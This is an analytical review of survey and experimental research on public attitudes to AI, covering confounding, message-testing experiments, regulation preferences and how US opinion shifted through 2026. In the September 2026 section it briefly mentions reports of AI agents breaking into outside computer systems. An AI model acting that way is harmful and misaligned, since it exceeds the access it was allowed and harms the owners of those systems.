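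A researcher who measured distrust perfectly would find no gap within each row. Actual survey questions measure trust less accurately. If a random fifth of these people ended up in the wrong row, the gap within each row would still be about 18 points. Controlling for trust would then remove only a quarter of the correlation, even though all of it is due to distrust.

This makes the coefficients in Bullock and colleagues' study hard to interpret. Controls reduced the link between perceived risk and support for a slowdown only from 0.60 to 0.49, which suggests that perceived risk has some effect of its own. But three of their trust measures are short scales about AI, and none measures distrust of institutions in general. Controlling for trust can also hide part of the real effect of perceived risk, if believing that AI is dangerous makes people trust it less and lower trust makes them want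 a slowdown.

Anxiety about technology could work as distrust does. Someone who dislikes most new technology may expect AI to be harmful and want it slowed down without having thought much about AI. Palm and colleagues' finding on caution and innovation makes this plausible, and they cite an earlier US study in which general scepticism about technology strongly predicted attitudes to uses of AI. Bullock and colleagues had no measure of anxiety about technology, so they could not control for it.

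Ideology is a less likely explanation for the correlation of 0.60, because political differences were small and inconsistent. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, ideology had no significant association with support for regulation. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans (a coefficient of 0.11 before the researchers added trust and risk), but political orientation made no difference to support for a slowdown. Right-leaning Americans were less supportive of passing regulation now on AI with subjective experience.

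People's policy views could also influence their beliefs about AI. For example, an illustrator who has lost work to image generators may want AI stopped for that reason and then find warnings about extinction more convincing. Bullock and colleagues say they couldn't test causation with their data.

### Would better-informed people want more regulation?

Claims that the public supports regulation only because it misunderstands AI need evidence of misunderstanding, and most of these studies don't provide any. Elsey and Moss, Bullock and colleagues, and Jain measured what people believe or expect, but had no correct answers to compare the responses with. The German survey asked people for a prediction about AI content, which nobody scored, and asked how well informed they felt. People who are confident but mistaken could also say they feel well informed.

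Lundgren and Tallberg gave respondents a short factual quiz in which they had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. The 23 percent who answered all three correctly supported regulation 0.26 points more on the seven-point scale than everyone else, with the same controls as before. This is some evidence against the idea that support depends on ignorance. But the quiz tested only basic facts, so a person could answer every question correctly and still greatly overestimate or underestimate what AI can do.

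Differences in how carefully people read the survey could explain part of the result. Someone who clicks at random will usually fail the quiz and will average 4 on the question about regulation, below the overall average of 5.3. When the survey had people choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals, those who passed the quiz favored safety over innovation about as strongly as the others did. If knowing more made people more alert to danger, those who passed should have favored safety more strongly.

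Even if knowledge does increase support for regulation, the effect looks small. If everyone who failed the quiz came to support regulation as much as otherwise similar people who passed, average support would rise by about 0.2 points. The true effect could be smaller or even negative, because Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who perceived the same level of risk. Their estimate therefore leaves out any support that people lose when knowledge makes them less afraid. Palm and colleagues cite German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw fewer risks and more benefits.

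None of these studies shows whether correcting people's mistakes about AI's abilities would change their support for regulation. A survey could provide some evidence by comparing the policy views of people who overestimate AI with those of people who underestimate it, using tasks on which its performance has been measured. Testing the effect of a correction would still require an experiment that gives accurate information to a randomly chosen group and not to others.

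## Experiments that change what people are told

A survey experiment randomly divides respondents into groups, gives each group different information or wording, and compares their answers. In the invented population where distrust of institutions made people both fear AI and want it slowed down, a coin toss could decide who reads an article about the dangers of AI. About half of the distrustful people would then read it, and the two groups would also be alike, on average, in age, politics and every other trait, measured or not. If the readers then supported a slowdown more than the others did, the article would be the likely cause, and the difference between the two averages would estimate its effect.

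Chance can still make the groups differ. With 500 people in each group and support near 50 percent, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 percentage points. Random assignment within an opt-in panel gives a fair estimate of the effect on those respondents, but other people may react differently.

Asking people questions before and after they hear something provides weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses this method at an event at Harvard University. People who go to such an event may be unusually open to its message, and answering the same questions twice can change the answers.

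Most survey experiments measure an effect within minutes of giving people a message. Some people will later forget the message or hear the opposite argument, and some may only have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers have to interview both groups again days or weeks later, without repeating the message. If many people drop out in between, the groups may no longer be alike.

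### Early experiments on wording

*Artificial intelligence: American attitudes and trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports several experiments from a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. One tested what people take the term "AI" to mean. Everyone saw the same list of technologies, but a random quarter said which ones used AI, and the others answered the same question about automation, machine learning or robotics.

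| Share who said the technology uses it | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |

In 2018, most people didn't count Google Search or film recommendations as AI, although both relied on it. More people counted machines that talk or move, and 64 percent counted social robots. A poll that asks about "AI" therefore measures opinion of whatever the term brings to mind, which at the time left out much of the AI that people used every day.

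Wording mattered much less for the statement that the technology requires careful management. Between 81 and 85 percent agreed, whether the statement named AI, robots or both.

Zhang and Dafoe also tested arguments about military competition with China. All respondents read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, and a control group read nothing more. A second group also read an argument that the United States must stay ahead, and a third read a warning that a race could lead to war. A fourth read the same warning, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's hope that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

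| Extra message | Agree: invest more in military AI | Disagree: invest more in military AI | Agree: work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead of China | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| Risk of war | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Shared danger and hope | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

The messages moved agreement by 3 points or less, well within the margin of error of about 6. People who read the argument for staying ahead were, if anything, slightly less keen on military investment. The largest change was a 6-point rise in disagreement after the warning about war. That is more than the 4.6 points chance would account for in a single comparison, but with a dozen such comparisons, one change this large could arise by chance. The control group had also read about the arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding a second paragraph.

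### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out and questions. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment. Instead, ChatGPT could have attracted investment, which sped up development and then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, people wouldn't necessarily give less attention to present harms.

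Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments on Prolific between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Two other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics.

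Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each one "or be capable of causing" it, which mixes two questions. The second study therefore had separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third used all three measures. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. A dash means the article gives no figure.

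| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and adjusted for the number of tests. Only the two increases in the top row and the 0.18 in the second row clearly remain statistically significant after the adjustment. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest gave the same answer. On a ten-point version of the same question in the third study, the increase was 0.31 and was not significant after the adjustment.

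Reading about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it. In the first study, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, rather than distracting them from that harm. Frightening headlines may make people uneasy about AI in general.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In the third study, which was larger, each person rated every outcome instead of one of each type. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, and the reported p-value implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The true effect is therefore unlikely to be a fall as large as the second study's.

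All groups in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. Some people may have chosen a high number for anything that sounded serious, without comparing the outcomes.

The experiments don't test every form of the distraction argument. People can rate two dangers as equally serious and still have time to campaign about only one. The earlier studies measured support for a petition on responsible AI, whether people signed it, and support for AI governance, but the main article reports only the results for beliefs. Governments, newspapers and research funders also have limited attention and money. An editor with room for one AI story can drop the one about biased hiring software, even if every reader would have cared about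 both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether it happens in institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Which messages people call compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about jobs and children work best at making people act, and warnings about extinction work worst. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper calls for mobilising the public behind AI regulation. The team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans from five online panels on October 20 and 21, 2025.

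The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. Respondents therefore saw each of the 18 messages about three times on average (15 × 4 / 18). A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children second, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's summary calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

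Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can pull down the average. This happened with the mental health theme, where people disliked a message that began "AI was a good therapist". Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Differently written messages about extinction might also have scored better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

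Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured only which messages the Americans in their test picked. They also had no control group that read nothing, so they couldn't tell whether any message made people more likely to act.

A message can rank last and still persuade people. Suppose 10 percent of people would sign a petition unprompted, 16 percent after a message about jobs and 14 percent after one about extinction. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message but still raise the number of signatures by 40 percent. The top-ranked message in a survey could also have no effect on what people do, because they may find a message compelling when they already agree with it.

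The foundation's own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore perform best in the test but lead people to retrain rather than write to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction scores badly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these theories apply to AI, and recommend controlled studies that measure what people do. The simplest such study would show each person one message or none, and count signatures.

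### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between policy packages whose features varied at random. The panel company Dynata recruited about 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Respondents first answered the questions about risk and regulation. They also rated how predictable AI's consequences were and whether their country should cooperate with others on global problems at some cost to its sovereignty. They then compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short text with a benefit and some concerns for each area. Every proposal had three features:

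- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of each one by comparing how often people choose proposals with and without it, while the other two average out. The table shows the change in the probability of being chosen, in percentage points. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

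| | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven countries | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

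The overall figure of 12.5 points understates how often respondents chose safety when the two proposals had different purposes. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57 percent, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time, since 0.57 × (61 − 39) is about 12.5. The same calculation gives about 69 percent in the UK, 65 percent in the US and 51 percent in China.

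Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety to innovation, but the evidence for India and China is weak. The Chinese estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect above about 3 points, so people there were close to indifferent. The Indian estimate is much less certain because the sample included few less educated people, and Dynata had to give them extra weight, counting some as 17 people each. The spread of the weights implies a design effect of about 6.7, so the sample of 2,060 Indians is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 300.

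Safety had a similar effect in all three areas, 12 to 14 points. The effects of the other features varied more by area. People had no clear preference between governments and firms for workplace rules, but preferred governments for policing and warfare. International rules had an advantage of 5 points for warfare and about 2 for the other areas.

**Differences by perceived risk.** People who saw AI as a risk favoured safety over innovation more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. So did people who thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. But the researchers measured these views and didn't randomise them, so the experiment doesn't show that worrying someone would make a promise of safety appeal to them more.

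The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Political ideology made little difference.

Respondents chose the proposal listed first 55.8 percent of the time and the second 44.2 percent. This difference of 11.6 points is nearly as large as the effect of safety and four times the effect of who would write the rules. Because the order was random, it does not bias the results, but its effect suggests that respondents' preferences were not very firm.

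The preference for government over firms also grew during the survey. Compared with the first subject area people saw, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The average was only 2.9 points, so people had hardly any preference for government at the start. Some respondents probably formed their opinion while answering, and such an opinion could easily fade.

Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and the average ratings differed little between proposals. A safety purpose added 0.22 points. The regression implies an average of about 4.8 for the most popular package (safety, government and international) and 4.5 for the least popular (innovation, firms and national), both above the neutral midpoint of 4. Lundgren and Tallberg say the least popular package resembles the current US approach and conclude that policy is out of line with what citizens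 want. The ratings suggest a milder mismatch, since respondents on average slightly supported even that package.

The wording may have favored safety, because "people's safety against AI harms" mentions people and a danger, while "technological innovation in AI" doesn't mention anyone who would benefit. The introductory texts on benefits and risks reduce this bias but may not remove it.

### Correcting what people believe

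These experiments varied the headlines, arguments and policy features that people saw. None gave people measured facts about what AI can do and then asked whether they wanted it regulated or slowed down. A limited search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 that did this with facts about capability, error rates, timelines or expert opinion found none.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which some officials received a prompt about AI's long-term effects, including an instruction to think about children born in the community today. These officials did not differ significantly from the others in whether they expected AI to be good or bad for the country up to 2100. This result concerns the officials' expectations, not their policy views.

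In the other experiment, from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and believing that its largest model had subjective experience. Each person read one of three randomly assigned versions of a project, one with safeguards, one without them and one as a control, and said whether they supported it. The version people read accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in their answers, while whether they were researchers or members of the public accounted for about 1 percent. Support for a project can therefore depend on what people are told about its safeguards, even when everyone imagines holding the same belief about the AI.

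This evidence does not show whether correcting an overestimate of AI changes policy views as much as correcting an underestimate. To find out, researchers could first ask people how often a particular system completes a defined task. Suppose the measured rate is 60 percent, and some people guess 90 while others guess 30. A random half of each group would learn the true figure, and everyone would then say how much regulation they want. Comparing the informed and uninformed halves of each group would show the effect of lowering an estimate by 30 points for the high guessers and raising it by 30 for the low guessers.

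The average across everyone would be a poor guide, because opposite changes in the two groups could cancel out.

Such an experiment also needs a large sample. If N people divide equally between the two kinds of guesser, and σ is the standard deviation of support for regulation, the standard errors are

2σ / √N for the average effect of the correction, and

4σ / √N for the difference between the two groups' effects.

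Answers to Lundgren and Tallberg's question on whether AI requires regulation had a standard deviation of 1.63 on the seven-point scale. With 2,000 people, the margin of error would be about 0.14 points for the average effect and 0.29 for the difference. Halving the margin for the difference would take 8,000 people, or more if the researchers wanted to interview them again a month later, because some would drop out.

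## How stable these attitudes are

Repeating a poll with a new sample shows whether the national average has moved, and breaking the results down by politics or age shows whether groups are moving apart. Only a panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, shows whether individuals keep their answers. In the United States, the average has moved less since 2023 than the news about AI might suggest, but liberals have become much more worried about extinction while conservatives have not. Many people also give a different answer when the same pollster asks them again four months later.

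### National averages since 2021

Pew has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results from all six.

| Interviews | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
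| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was only a few weeks old. Since then the share who are mainly concerned has stayed between 50 and 52 percent, and chance alone could produce differences that small. (The 2021 question described AI at more length, but the result was almost the same as in 2022.)

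The Ipsos surveys found a similar jump across many countries. In Stanford HAI's chart of the results, the average share who say AI products make them nervous rose from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and it was 52 percent again in 2025. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 52 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2025. Ipsos changed its list of countries during this period, so small changes in the averages mean little. Opinion in a single country can also change sharply while the average stays steady. In India, for example, nervousness rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025.

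YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity, and their answers have varied more than those in Pew's series. The 2023 results come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and YouGov's repeat that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* is the source for the December 2024 result. YouGov published the two 2025 results together, and the latest result is from YouGov (2026). A dash marks a figure missing from the published summaries.

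| Interviews | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 19% | 46% | 13% |
| November 20, 2023 | 18% | 43% | 11% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | – | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | – |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 16% | 43% | – |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 18% | 45% | 18% |

If all these samples had weights like those of the 2026 survey, the margin of error would be about 4 points for the fall from 46 to 36 percent and about 5 for the rise from 36 to 45, so both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. The fall is harder to interpret than the rise since late 2024, because the 2023 results come from one-day polls and the later ones from long questionnaires about AI.

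Other pollsters also found that opinion of AI was least negative around early 2025. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. YouGov found that the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in April 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

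Pew could easily have missed a dip, because it asked its question in August 2024 and June 2025, before and after YouGov's lowest results. Its question also compares concern with excitement, so someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is alarmed now would give the same answer both times. The share of people expecting job losses, which Pew measures separately, rose 7 points between 2024 and 2026, while the concern figure hardly changed.

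US opinion most plausibly turned sharply against AI in the first half of 2023, partially recovered until about early 2025, and has since returned to roughly the 2023 level. Views of what AI can do have shifted slowly. Gallup found that the share who think AI drives worse than people fell by 7 points between 2023 and 2026, and the shares who think it gives worse financial and medical advice fell by 6 and 5 points. Most of the movement was towards thinking that AI does these things about as well as people, not better.

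### September 2026 as a test

If opinion on AI were very sensitive to events, it should have shifted in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, and reports of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems all drew heavy coverage. Few pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after these events, but three comparisons are possible.

| Belief | Before | September 2026 |
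|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March) | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew Research Center, then Labow) | 63% (early 2026) | 64% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Morning Consult) | 39% (August) | 44% |

The first row is the best evidence on attitudes, because the same pollster asked a new sample the same question. Quinnipiac University Poll describes the result as "little changed", and the share expecting more good than harm was 34 percent both times. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change in the share expecting more harm than good was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. That rules out a large jump in the harm people expect from AI in their own lives, but fear of catastrophe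 could still have jumped, since a person can become more afraid of rogue AI without expecting it to affect their daily life.

Two YouGov headlines from the same month suggest a larger change in attitudes. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on interviews from September 18 to 21, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. But YouGov had already recorded rising concern in the United States during 2025, and neither headline shows how much of the increase is a reaction to September's news rather than part of that longer trend.

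There is little later evidence. In the AIMS survey of November 2026, 69 percent of respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent two years earlier, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even a clear change could not be traced to a single event. Coxon resigned on September 8, the day OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and the midterm election campaign was under way. One of those stories might have frightened people while another impressed them. Other events in the six months between Quinnipiac's March and September polls could also have changed people's answers. There is no comparison group, because news this prominent reached people all over the country.

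A pollster who interviewed a fresh random sample every day could compare people interviewed just before a story broke with people interviewed just after. That would narrow the possible causes of a change in opinion to the events of a day or two, but reliably detecting a 3-point change would still take several thousand interviews on each side.

### How a steady average can hide change

Quinnipiac's 55 and 53 percent come from polls of different people, so comparing them can't show how many individuals changed their answers. In this invented example, the same 1,000 people answer two polls.

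| | Second poll: more harm | Second poll: any other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poll: more harm | 380 | 150 | 530 |
| First poll: any other answer | 150 | 320 | 470 |
| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

Both polls would report 53 percent, even though 300 of the 1,000 people, or 30 percent, changed their answer, 150 in each direction. Of the 530 who expected more harm the first time, only 380 did so the second time.

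Changes in different groups can cancel out in the same way, as they did in Gallup's surveys. The national share who think AI does more harm than good was almost the same in 2023 and 2026, at 40 and 39 percent. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 to 47 percent, moving from well below the national average to well above it. If adults under 30 make up about a fifth of all adults, the share among adults 30 and over must have fallen from about 42 percent to about 37.

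### The same people asked twice

For its 2026 panel study, the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 US adults in February and March, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. Since 93 percent took part in both rounds, dropouts can't have distorted the comparison much.

Annenberg Public Policy Center reports how closely people's answers in the two waves were correlated.

| Question | Correlation between waves |
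|---|---|
| How often they use AI | 0.66 |
| AI's expected impact on the US over ten years | 0.64 |
| How much they have heard about AI | 0.56 |
| New data centers in their area | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.64 means that the spring answers account for about 41 percent of the variation in the summer answers (0.64 squared). It can also give a rough idea of how many people switched sides. If opinions follow a bell-shaped distribution, the share who land on opposite sides of the midpoint in the two waves is

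arccos(r) / π,

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For 0.64 this gives 28 percent, close to the 30 percent in the invented example. The real question had five answers, and many people chose the middle one, so 28 percent is only an approximation. The correlation also covers just 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because the others were unsure in at least one wave. People who move in and out of "not sure" therefore don't count as changing their answer, which makes opinion look a little more stable than it is.

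People sometimes change their answers without changing their minds. Nobody can have heard less about AI in July than in March, yet the share who said they had heard "a great deal" fell from 27 to 23 percent, and the correlation was only 0.56. People probably weren't sure what counts as "a great deal" and judged it differently each time. The same must be true of "somewhat negative" and "very negative", so some of the apparent switching on AI's impact comes from inconsistent use of the scale.

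Interviewing the same people twice also measures the average change more precisely, because each person is compared with themselves. Among people interviewed twice, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 percentage points, with an error range from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise. Comparing the two full samples gives a range about a third wider.

Data centers were the one topic on which opinion moved, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, and strong opposition from 31 to 44 percent. The increase was similar in both parties, at 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. A correlation between people's earlier and later answers wouldn't reveal such a shift, because it would be a perfect 1 if everyone had become more hostile by exactly one step on the scale.

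Two waves can't show whether people who changed their answers later changed them back, and four months is a short time. A third interview with the same people after September would have been the best test of the effect of that month's events.

### Are liberals and conservatives moving apart?

In 2023, YouGov found that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

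The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance. Even if each poll had interviewed only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be about 10 points. But some of the rise could come from people changing their label. Someone who called themselves moderate in 2023 and liberal in 2026 would alter the liberal figure without changing their view of AI.

If about a quarter of adults are liberals, the 19-point rise among them should have added nearly 5 points to the national figure, but that figure was about the same in April 2026 as in 2023. Either much of the rise came after April or concern fell among people who are neither liberal nor conservative. YouGov's April results fit a late rise, since 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned, a gap well within the margin of error. But many Democrats are moderates, so party is an imperfect substitute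 for ideology.

How partisan AI looks in 2026 depends a good deal on the question.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov, April) | 51% | 41% | 10 |
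| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov, April) | 52% | 48% | 4 |

Democrats and Republicans differ most in how many of them choose the strongest answers. Most Republicans are concerned about AI, but Democrats are much more likely to be *very* concerned. One would expect a partisan divide to begin this way, with one party feeling more strongly before the two take opposite sides.

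There is less evidence that the party gaps are growing. In Annenberg's panel, the gap in negative expectations went from 7 points in the spring to 5 in the summer, and the gap in support for more regulation went from 24 to 22. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group, which brought them closer to everyone else. Clearer Thinking, a website that offers decision-making tools, found no significant effect of political alignment on Americans' overall concern about AI.

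Pollsters even disagree about which party's opposition to data centers has grown faster. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll by Politico and Public First in which 53 percent of Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home. The article says that hostility had grown faster among Democrats, but Annenberg found at least as much growth among Republicans. The YouGov trend is the strongest evidence of polarisation, but it concerns a single question, and other questions don't yet show the same split.

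### How firmly people hold their views

If people are making up their minds about AI, fewer should say "not sure" over time. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share with no opinion on whether AI will do more harm or good in their lives fell from 18 percent in April 2025 to 11 percent in March 2026, and was 13 percent in September. But YouGov's "not sure" share on AI ending humanity was higher in 2026 than in either 2023 poll. It was 22 percent among people without a college degree and 10 percent among those with one.

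Uncertainty is greater still on policy details, although most people seem to have decided that they want more regulation. In the same YouGov survey, 30 percent weren't sure whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. Only 11 percent were unsure whether AI should be more or less regulated, and 75 percent wanted more.

Some answers also suggest that people hadn't thought the question through. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. Forty-seven percent said AI is better at translating now, and 45 percent said it will be better in a decade. For creating software, the figures were 34 and 37 percent. Many people probably gave their general impression of AI both times, rather than expecting almost no progress at these tasks in ten years. Respondents did expect some progress at driving, where the share rose from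 14 to 22 percent.

Beliefs about jobs are similarly unsteady. In August 2024, 48 percent of US workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry. The share was 31 percent in June 2025 and 41 percent in April 2026. Changes that large are unlikely to be chance, even in samples of about 500 workers. Yet in the same three surveys, the share worried about losing their own job or hours to AI barely moved, at 34, 35 and 36 percent. This suggests that workers' expectations about their industry weren't firm, since such large changes should otherwise have affected how safe they felt. But worry about their own jobs hasn't always been that steady. MarketingProfs reports that 72 percent of respondents weren't concerned in late 2024, so at most 28 percent were.

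Answers can change surprisingly little when the subject of the question changes. In March 2026, YouGov asked about the end of the human race without mentioning AI, and 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would cause it. This should have worried at least as many people as AI alone, because technology includes both AI and nuclear weapons. The figure for AI was slightly higher, at 45 percent, though the difference could be chance. YouGov's April 2023 results also suggest that people answer such questions loosely, since 25 percent thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44 percent for AI.

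Question wording affects how many Americans express a negative view of AI more than it affects whether negative views outnumber positive ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used different questions and answer options. Fewer people took a side when a survey offered a middle answer, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Polls on data centers show the same pattern. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found 65 percent opposed to an AI data center in their community. Annenberg, polling at about the same time, offered "neither" as an answer and found 49 percent opposed. Among people who took a side, opposition was 73 percent in one poll and 70 percent in the other.

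The evidence that attitudes are hardening is strongest on the general question of whether AI is good or bad. Americans have leaned the same way since 2023, whatever the wording, and even a month like September 2026 didn't obviously change that. Views could harden further as AI becomes more familiar, because people who say they know a great deal about it are the most likely to be very concerned (50 percent, compared with 31 percent of those who say they know hardly anything). Views on extinction, particular policies and the future of work seem more weakly held, because people's answers vary with the question format and are often hard to reconcile with each other.

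Weakly held views can change quickly once an issue affects people directly, as opposition to data centers did. In a conversation published by The Argument, Lakshya Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans politically once the Supreme Court did it. Polls on AI may have the same limitation, since they record how people react to the idea of an AI disaster, which most of them have never experienced.
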